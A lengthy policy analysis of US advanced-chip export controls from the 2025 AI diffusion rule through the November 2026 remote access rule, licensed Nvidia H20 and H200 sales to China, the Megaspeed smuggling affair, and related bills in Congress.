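In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule to ration advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, but didn't replace it until BIS issued a new one in November 2026. Anthropic had asked the Trump administration to keep the diffusion rule and strengthen it.

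### How the diffusion rule would have worked

Before January 2025, exporters of advanced chips needed licences only for certain countries and for companies headquartered in places under a US arms embargo. The diffusion rule extended the requirement to the whole world and then made exceptions. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared it to the rationing system the Allies used in the First World War. BIS sorted countries into three groups:

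- The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could import chips with few restrictions.
- A middle group of about 150 countries, by the count in Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, faced a limit on the total computing power each could import. It included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).
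- China, Russia, Iran and the other arms-embargoed countries, along with Macau, remained almost entirely cut off.

A company's access to chips depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it operated. The German subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, could not import chips as freely as a German company could.

Buyers in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so this came to about 1,700 chips. Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the buyer's country reached its limit, so importers in the same country would compete for what remained.

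Companies that wanted to build large data centres could avoid that competition by becoming approved operators. American and partner-country companies could apply for "universal" status, which let them build almost anywhere with a single authorisation. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. Companies from the middle group could apply for "national" status, which covered named locations up to a set size. Hughes Hubbard & Reed noted that a national operator could get more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its entire country. BIS was using access to chips to make foreign data centres more secure, since operators had to meet security and reporting conditions.

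The rule also contained the first US export control on model weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), it covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS claimed authority over such weights worldwide. A Chinese company that rented American chips in Malaysia to train a large closed model would therefore probably have needed a licence to send the weights home. It could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the weights, as many Chinese developers do anyway.

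### Who wanted to keep it

Anthropic wrote to BIS on 29 April 2025, about two weeks before exporters had to start complying. In Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the company said that it "strongly supports" the rule. It asked for three changes, listed in Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025):

1. Middle-group countries with secure data centres should get more chips, through agreements between governments that prevent smuggling.
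2. BIS should lower the allowance of 1,700 chips, because smugglers could place several orders just below it, each worth about $40 million.
3. Congress should give BIS more money for enforcement.

The first change would have loosened the rule for some countries, and the second would have tightened it for all of them. Anthropic also warned that delay would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips.

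Most of Anthropic's reasons concerned competition with China. It pointed out that since late 2021, American developers had increased the compute in their training runs fivefold each year, while Chinese developers had increased theirs threefold. These figures are decent evidence for the older controls on China, but they don't show that limits on Poland or India would help. For those limits, Anthropic cited the danger of smuggling and its wish to have the largest data centres built in America.

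Anthropic did mention one danger from AI itself. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice than earlier models on important steps in making a biological weapon, although the company added that the model still made several critical errors. Anthropic argued from this that the technology must not end up "in the wrong hands", and then asked for stronger export controls.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also wanted any revised rule to stay focused on compute. It asked for better enforcement against smuggling and for a balance between spreading American AI and preventing rivals from overtaking it (CNAS 2025). ARI's Brad Carson had welcomed the original diffusion rule in January.

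### Who wanted to scrap it

NVIDIA attacked the rule in January as a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret". The cloud company Oracle called it "simply incomprehensible and unworkable" in *America Last* (2025). Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck, complained that the rule put Israel in the same middle group as Yemen. Brookings argued that the limits would create a worldwide shortage of computing power by government order.

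Seven Republican senators asked Lutnick in April to withdraw the rule, according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. They thought it would drive customers to "unregulated cheap substitutes" from China. This is the dependence argument applied to countries that aren't American adversaries, where it is stronger. No government was pressing a company in Poland to use Huawei's chips, so a shortage of American ones might well have been what made it try them.

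Oracle insisted that American industry did not oppose tighter export controls in principle. The dispute was largely about countries in the diffusion rule's middle tier. This put the advocates in a weak position, because a China hawk could favour the harshest limits on China and still see no reason to ration chips to India.

### A rescission that took eighteen months

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, BIS announced that it planned to rescind it. Until it formally did so, its enforcement officials were to ignore the new requirements, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS also promised a replacement and a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden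 Exits* (2025). News outlets reported that the rule was already gone, as in Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, but the formal rescission came only with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said it was withdrawing the rule because the rule burdened companies, offended trading partners by giving them "second-tier" status, and "stifled American innovation".

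The decision not to enforce the diffusion rule did not affect older controls, such as the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that this requirement was still in force.

BIS published three other documents in May 2025 alongside the withdrawal:

- The first warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US law. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably developed or made them in violation of export controls, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025).
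- The second warned chip suppliers about data centres that train models for Chinese companies. If the models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, the supplier might need a licence and the data-centre company might end up on the Entity List.
- The third described signs that a buyer might be diverting chips, and advised exporters how to check.

The second document shows that BIS already knew about remote access. But it did not restrict ordinary commercial rentals, and exporters had to judge whether a model might help an army.

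Trump was in the Gulf that week. Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and the American and UAE governments announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Both countries still needed US licences for advanced chips, but without fixed national limits the administration could settle the quantities deal by deal.

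Finance News Network reported that officials were considering this kind of bilateral licensing, partly because it would provide leverage in trade talks. Anthropic had also suggested agreements between governments, but to improve security. The officials were also considering cutting the licence-free allowance from 1,700 chips to 500, which would have met Anthropic's second request.

No replacement appeared that summer. By late July, the administration was debating whether to issue one at all, according to two industry sources cited in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the government to preserve two parts of the old rule: an incentive for companies to keep most of their computing power for training frontier models in the United States, and strict security in overseas data centres. Both were close to what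 Anthropic had asked for in April.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies had three ways to get computing power they couldn't import. They could rent it from data centres abroad, have someone divert chips to China, or design their own chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. The rule addresses all three.

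The rental control applies to data centres in any foreign country. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of remote computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one. In H200s, the threshold is:

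12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent 757 H200s to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a licence. According to National Law Review, it would first exceed the limit with 95 standard eight-chip servers, or four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300. Even at their theoretical peak, 757 H200s would take more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations that the diffusion rule used to define a leading model. That many chips is enough for many business uses and for research on smaller models, but far too few to train a frontier model.

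A supplier has to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, or can't, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The control also covers a non-Chinese customer that rents chips to train models for a Chinese company.

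Under the rule, a data centre that begins renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies needs permission even if it imported its chips years ago, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The control nevertheless has several gaps:

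- BIS will review licence applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so a friendly administration could approve large rentals.
- Data centres inside the United States fall outside the text, because their chips have never left the country.
- A Chinese company could apparently rent several hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be inconvenient for a large training run, but it could work well for inference.
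- Systems that only rank or recommend products and content are exempt if the exporter reports them to BIS. Online retailers and social media companies use such systems.

To prevent diversion, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American parent companies are exempt as long as their suppliers report to BIS every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the UAE, with an exception for transactions among approved organisations, although most other law firms' summaries omit the UAE. The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported.

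The third part concerns foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. BIS already presumed that an advanced chip needed a licence unless the foundry could show that it didn't, and it now accepts fewer ways of showing this. Foundries and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorised". Designers based in Taiwan and many allied countries can qualify, but Israeli designers can't, so any without BIS approval face immediate disruption.

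| | AI diffusion rule | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Date and status | Issued January 2025, never enforced, formally rescinded November 2026 | In effect since 19 November 2026, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Where chips need a licence | Everywhere, with exceptions for partners | Countries already covered, five new ones and, by one account, the UAE; any foreign data centre above the rental threshold |
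| Main limit | Total computing power each middle-group country could import | Remote computing power a data centre provides to Chinese and other embargoed companies |
| Amount allowed without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, about 1,700 H200s | 12 million TPP of rentals per data centre or linked group, 757 H200s |
| Large operators | Universal and national approval | No general approval scheme |
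| Foundries | Left mainly to a separate rule that month | Tighter limits, depending on who designed the chip |
| Model weights | Closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations | No control |

The new rule puts fewer limits on friendly countries, as the industry had asked, and stricter ones on Chinese companies. Courts may strike it down. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over such services, which suggests it doubted it already had that authority.

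BIS now claims that the 2023 rule already imposed part of this restriction, by requiring a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It invited companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review criticised the claim, since many companies in the region had never noticed such a requirement.

The removal of the weight control matters most to people worried about the theft of dangerous models. By then, however, BIS had another way to restrict models. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a private letter limiting foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and the company took the model offline within days of its release, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted on the podcast that the administration had introduced this control while leaving Biden's controls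 on models unenforced. A letter can take effect within hours, but it gives other developers no standard to follow and doesn't protect weights that BIS hasn't addressed in a letter.

### Who wrote the new rule

BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, as WilmerHale noted. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, called BIS's statement unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, which relayed a report from the South China Morning Post. BIS still issued the rule in the name of its head, Jeffrey Kessler.

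Rhodium Group likewise attributes the rule to the Treasury and the council, and calls the episode "Bessent's Commerce coup". It may be relying on BIS's announcement, so its account adds little independent confirmation. The public quarrel in the Cabinet is better evidence. On 13 November, Bessent said that the Treasury and three other agencies had for months favoured restricting Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under investigation. "Commerce has the pen," he told CNBC, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Three days later, BIS published a rule that the Treasury had helped to write.

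Officials probably drafted much of the 132-page rule before the Megaspeed scandal, since they are unlikely to have written it in three days, or even in the week after the scandal broke. The scandal made it harder for Lutnick to block the rule. Trump acknowledged the disagreement on the day of the release and suggested that Lutnick had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

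The best evidence that safety advocates influenced the rule is that they had asked for something similar. In June 2026, ARI's Eric Gastfriend and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI signed a request for five measures, including limits on remote access. Rhodium Group also puts Anthropic and "many tech hawks" on the same side of the debate over tighter controls. But the similarity is weak evidence, because so many others wanted to limit remote access. The House had passed a bill on the subject, BIS had supported it, and FDD Action, which organised the June request, had its own reasons to care about China.

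Bessent's later remarks suggest that the advocates hadn't persuaded him of their wider case. On 20 November he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The June request was for congressional review of chip exports, and Amodei wanted to stop all chip shipments to China. The rule also contains nothing about the safety of American models, and it abolished the only provision of the diffusion rule that dealt directly with models.

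Three days before BIS released the rule, David Sacks accused safety groups of wanting the government to control "all the models and all the chips". He was discussing Jensen Huang's resignation on the podcast that Freedom Bunker reported, and offered no evidence about who was drafting the rule. His co-host Jason Calacanis pointed to China hawks who had lost the earlier argument over chip sales, but admitted he was speculating.

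Neither Rhodium Group nor the law firms that analysed the rule mention a safety group in connection with its drafting. Advocates may still have influenced it privately, since a conversation with Treasury or National Security Council staff might leave no public trace. But the officials on record as writing the rule had been fighting the Commerce Department over diverted chips, and that dispute explains the rule well enough without the advocates' involvement.

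## The approved chip sales to China and why few chips moved

The Trump administration approved two Nvidia chip models for sale in China, the H20 in the summer of 2025 and the far more powerful H200 that December. Few chips reached Chinese buyers in the months after either decision. By May 2026 BIS had licensed nearly 880,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese customers, but none of them had shipped.

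### The H20, from restriction to revenue share

In mid-April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Officials said they wanted to keep the chip out of Chinese supercomputers, and later said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). AMD's MI308, a similar chip, came under the same restriction.

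Three months later the administration reversed its position, and Nvidia announced on 14 July that officials had promised to approve its licences. Hawkins (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* that the reversal followed trade talks in Geneva and London, after which Washington lifted several other export controls and China allowed more sales of rare-earth minerals. Trump's team had insisted throughout that the H20 was not up for discussion, but Treasury Secretary Bessent now called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

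ARI's Brad Carson had told the Commerce Department in April that restricting the H20 would give it leverage in the trade dispute. The administration used the restriction as leverage, then lifted it. Carson and the hawks sent a joint letter on 28 July, but the administration did not restore the restriction.

In August Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China. The sum would have been modest. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and AMD reportedly sharing 15% of their China GPU revenue* calculated that the two companies' total sales in China over a year were $23.2 billion, and that 15 percent of that was less than $3.5 billion. The deal covered only some of their chips, so the government would have received less than that.

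Critics objected mainly to the precedent. John Moolenaar questioned the deal's legal basis and warned against giving the government an incentive to license sales that would improve China's AI, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). Some former officials raised a similar objection to the trade talks, pointing out that the United States used to reject Chinese attempts to bargain over export controls, according to the Congressional Research Service.

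The approval led to few sales that year. Nvidia said in August that it hadn't shipped an H20 to China for months, and in September Jensen Huang avoided saying whether the licences were coming, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls* (2025). AMD got some licences for the MI308. TweakTown's *AMD gets export licenses approval for China-specific Instinct MI308 GPUs* reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still left the chip out of the company's sales forecast because she was unsure of demand. Chinese state media had meanwhile attacked the H20 as "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe".

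### The H200 decision and its conditions

Huang concluded that China wanted a better chip. He told reporters on 3 December 2025 that "we can't degrade the chips that we sell to China" because the Chinese "won't accept that", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He discussed export controls with Trump the same day. Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to "approved customers" in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

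The government could not charge for the licences directly, because the Export Control Reform Act bans fees for licence applications. In January 2026 Trump instead imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to a customer abroad, as Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explained. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggested in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that the tariff might be a way to collect the money without breaking the ban.

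TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip sold to China would not normally pass through the United States. But the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued that month offered case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and kept the presumption of denial for H200s sent to China from anywhere else. The chips therefore had to travel from Taiwan to the United States, incur the tariff there, and pass a laboratory test before going to China.

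To get case-by-case review, an exporter had to certify that the sale met these conditions:

- **American supply.** Exports to China must not delay any order from a customer in the United States. Making the chips must not use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
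- **Use.** The sale must not break the existing rules on military uses and banned buyers.
- **Customer checks.** The buyer must screen its own customers and stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- **Testing.** Before export, an independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. It can test a sample from each batch.

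The volume condition lets one chip go to China for every two that go to American customers. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. This is generous for an older chip that has already sold well in the United States, and the condition doesn't limit how many chips a single Chinese company may buy.

The laboratory test confirms that Nvidia has not shipped anything more powerful than an H200, but it can't establish who will use the chip a year later. For that, BIS relies largely on the buyer's own screening, although it said it would routinely check what applicants certified. None of the conditions in BIS's summary of the rule concerns how safely the buyer develops AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the policy on commercial grounds, saying controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has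 Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

The change did not cover Chinese companies' data centres abroad, which still faced a presumption of denial.

### Approvals and deliveries

Most public information about the licences comes from BIS records that Brian Mast published on 19 November 2026, using a power in the Export Control Reform Act. The records cover applications from December 2025 to 11 May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

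BIS approved about 26 percent of the quantity the companies requested. It did not necessarily refuse the rest, since reviews were taking months and some applications may still have been waiting.

The largest approvals went to China's best-known technology companies. The figures below come from Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) and *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), an article by the conservative outlet RedState, which reviewed the records.

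| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 | When the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | Not among the listed buyers the committee named |
| DiDi | 99,780 | Not among the listed buyers the committee named |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |

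Companies now on the Pentagon's list account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risk. His criticism is strongest for Tencent, which was on the list before anyone applied. BIS approved the sales to Alibaba, Baidu and BYD before they were listed. The list is also separate from BIS's Entity List, so it did not oblige BIS to refuse. The Commerce Department replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements.

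The exporters' assurances also look weak. The committee said that every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low", although it suspected that some of the proposed intermediaries were fronts for smuggling.

Deliveries began only in the summer. On 14 July Kessler told Mast's committee that "very few" H200s had shipped, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. BIS was still approving new buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* by Tom's Hardware. Reuters later reported deliveries of about that size to several large Chinese internet companies.

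Nvidia's accounts suggest larger sales. In August the company expected almost no revenue from Chinese data centres in the quarter to 25 October, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*, but its licensed Hopper sales to China came to $2.4 billion. Nvidia didn't say how much of this came from the H200.

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that 1,700 advanced chips cost about $40 million. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy around 100,000 chips, several times the known deliveries to the mainland. Buyers may have taken delivery of some in Hong Kong, where Chinese regulators were sending most of the licensed chips. This rough estimate suggests that Nvidia sold perhaps a tenth as many chips as BIS had approved by May, rather than almost none.

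Even 10,000 H200s are useful, since they could perform 10^26 operations in about four months at their theoretical peak. All 880,000 approved chips could do the same in about 32 hours if each were as fast as an H200.

The sales stopped in November. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

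### Megaspeed and the crisis at Nvidia

Licensed sales are only one way for Nvidia's chips to reach China. US authorities suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips for data centres, helped divert some to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The case became a political crisis on 29 October 2026, when the New York Times published a story about Alice Huang, who had been an executive at Megaspeed and was close to Jensen Huang. According to the story, American intelligence officials believed she was an asset of China's intelligence services (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Beijing denies that she is a spy. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her but testified that he did not believe she was a spy and had never given her sensitive information about Nvidia.

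Officials and Nvidia disagree about who should have acted against Megaspeed, and when. Huang testified that he learned of a government investigation in 2024. Nvidia later tried to inspect its chips at Megaspeed's sites, where many were still in boxes. Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to see all of them, according to The Korea Times. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

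Seventeen months later, on 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. According to the New York Times account that Lau and colleagues cite, Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The delay gave Lutnick's critics an obvious complaint, though the order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia's lawyers stopped the investigation.

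House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. Reuters reported that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out, and that legislators also blamed him for the administration's refusal to add dozens of other Chinese companies to the Entity List, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*.

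In July 2025, Nvidia said the US government had assured it that it would receive licences to sell its H20 chip to China. The following month, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about security risks in the H20 and discouraged domestic companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter ending in October. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

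Trump and Vice President JD Vance had both pressed the board to reverse its decision. Trump said he feared a financial collapse. Huang testified that Vance told him the administration was willing to assure the board that his return would not endanger national security, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The administration thus helped Nvidia's leading advocate of sales to China get his job back on the same day it blacklisted his former customer.

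Huang answered questions from House members in private on 1 December and from the Senate Banking Committee in public on 3 December. He told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said that Nvidia had obeyed export laws and had never knowingly diverted chips. He also said that the smuggling happened far down a supply chain Nvidia didn't control. The company had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible but was still investigating.

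Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified to the House committees on 2 December. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. KIOS reported that Mast thought the company's controls suited a maker of video game chips. The confusion over who is responsible for compliance matters for the H200 because BIS depends on exporters to judge their customers and certify their findings.

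The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia in its smuggling investigations but doesn't regard the company as a target, a person familiar with the matter told NPR. The affair also revived the effort to attach chip limits to the yearly defence bill.

### Why so few approved chips reached the mainland

Beijing's import policy explains most of the gap between approved sales and deliveries in 2026. Chinese customs officers turned H200s away early in January. Later that month, while Huang was visiting China, Beijing approved a first batch of several hundred thousand, according to The Business Times' *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s H200*. Sowa's *Chiny z zielonym światłem na zakup amerykańskich chipów*, citing Reuters, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together received permission for more than 400,000, with conditions that officials did not disclose.

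By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, many of which could buy up to 75,000 chips each, but the firms had pulled out of purchases after guidance from their government. In July Beijing planned to let leading AI companies buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). China's planning agency still had to approve every order.

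Regulators wanted most of the chips kept in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them. Tom's Hardware calculated that one company's allowance of 100,000 H200s would need 125 megawatts, while all of Hong Kong's data centres together have about 581 megawatts. By November around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. American licensing can't explain why these chips went no further, since they had already been made and shipped to Hong Kong.

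Beijing wanted to protect the market for Chinese chipmakers. It also reportedly feared that the H200s had hidden vulnerabilities, partly because they passed through the United States on the way to China, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Washington had chosen that route so it could collect its 25 percent and test the chips. The administration's terms may therefore have made the chips harder to sell.

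Licensing probably explains more of the delay in 2025 and early 2026. BIS had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and Kessler insisted on examining almost every application himself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that applications took months and that BIS processed about 25 percent fewer licences. The January rule then added testing and paperwork. These problems could delay sales, but they can't explain why buyers who had licences still didn't order.

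Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January, far more than Nvidia could have supplied even with both governments' permission. By the autumn, though, Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of finished chips that it could not sell.

The shortage of newer chips may help explain why Nvidia could afford to stop shipping H200s to China. Kress said the company had such a large backlog of orders for its latest products that the November rule on remote access would not reduce its revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If so, Nvidia lost little by giving up a few billion dollars of sales to China.

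Political pressure in Washington best explains the timing of the halt. Kress announced it five days after Huang resigned and one day after BIS released the rule on remote access, when members of both parties were calling for tighter controls. But Nvidia never cited politics, and Beijing's refusal to admit the chips would have been reason enough. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped. American politics may also have had an earlier, indirect effect, because Reuters reported that unspecified changes on the American side had prompted Beijing's guidance to buyers in the spring.

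Beijing's import policy did more than any American decision to keep H200s out of mainland China in 2026, and safety advocates can't take credit for it. They also can't rely on it, because Beijing relaxed the policy in August, and if it does so again, any licences that remain valid would allow far more chips through. It is harder to judge whether advocates contributed to Nvidia's decision to stop, because the company has not disclosed its reasons.

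The advocates have a better claim to credit for the conditions in the January rule. ARI and American Compass had argued the previous autumn that Chinese buyers should not get chips ahead of Americans, and BIS required exporters to certify almost the same thing. This suggests that the argument reached the administration, though it may have done so through Banks and Warren, who had also made it. It would be a small success, since BIS adopted the conditions as part of a decision to allow sales that ARI wanted to prevent.

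The administration's refusal to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China would be a larger success for advocates. Nvidia asked to sell these newer and more powerful chips there, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Washington, rather than Beijing, kept these chips out, as advocates and hawks had both wanted. But officials had their own military and commercial reasons to refuse, and Trump has since suggested that he might allow the sales in two or three years.

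## The bills in Congress to restore limits

US law lets the Commerce Department allow or block exports of advanced chips without Congress's approval. Since 2025, members of both parties have tried to change that, mostly by attaching chip bills to the annual defence bill. They came close in 2025 with a bill to give American buyers priority. They tried again in 2026 with a larger package, and that year's defence bill had not been finalised as of 4 December.

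| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Votes and status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks (R), Warren (D) | Make exporters offer advanced chips to Americans before selling them to China | Passed the Senate inside the 2026 defence bill in October 2025; left out of the final bill that December |
| SAFE Chips Act | Ricketts (R), Coons (D) | Freeze the limits on chips for China for 30 months | Introduced in December 2025; not among the bills in the 2027 package |
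| AI Overwatch Act | Mast (R), Banks (R), Warren (D) | Let Congress review and block chip sales; the revised text bans the most advanced ones | House committee approved it in January 2026; in the proposed Senate defence text |
| Chip Security Act | Cotton (R), Huizenga (R), Foster (D) | Require location tracking on advanced chips | House committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026; in the proposed Senate defence text |
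| MATCH Act | Ricketts (R), Schumer (D), Risch (R), Kim (D) | Press allies to stop supplying chipmaking tools to China | House committee had approved a version by July 2026; in the proposed Senate defence text |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lawler (R) | Give the Commerce Department authority over rented computing power | Passed the House; not yet law |

### What each bill would do

The GAIN AI Act would have made exporters sign a certificate. According to Brookings, a company seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to a "country of concern" would have had to declare that:

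- it had offered the chips to American buyers first, through a public notice
- it had no backlog of American orders for them
- it could not reasonably foresee that the sale would cause a backlog in the following 12 months

Transformer reported that the rules would also have barred exporters from offering foreign buyers better prices. The rules would have applied to about two dozen countries, including China, and to others that host an adversary's military or intelligence base.

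The bill's strictness would have depended on the supply of chips. During a shortage, few exporters could honestly have signed the certificate, so the bill would have worked much like a ban, but it would have stopped very few exports when chips were plentiful.

The Jerusalem Post reported that the SAFE Chips Act would require the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to refuse licences to sell buyers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea any chip better than those they could already get. After that, the department would only have to brief Congress a month before changing the rules. Senators introduced the bill in early December 2025, while the administration was still considering H200 sales. If Congress had passed it at once, the bill would have kept the H200 out of China until about June 2028, some seven months before the end of Trump's term.

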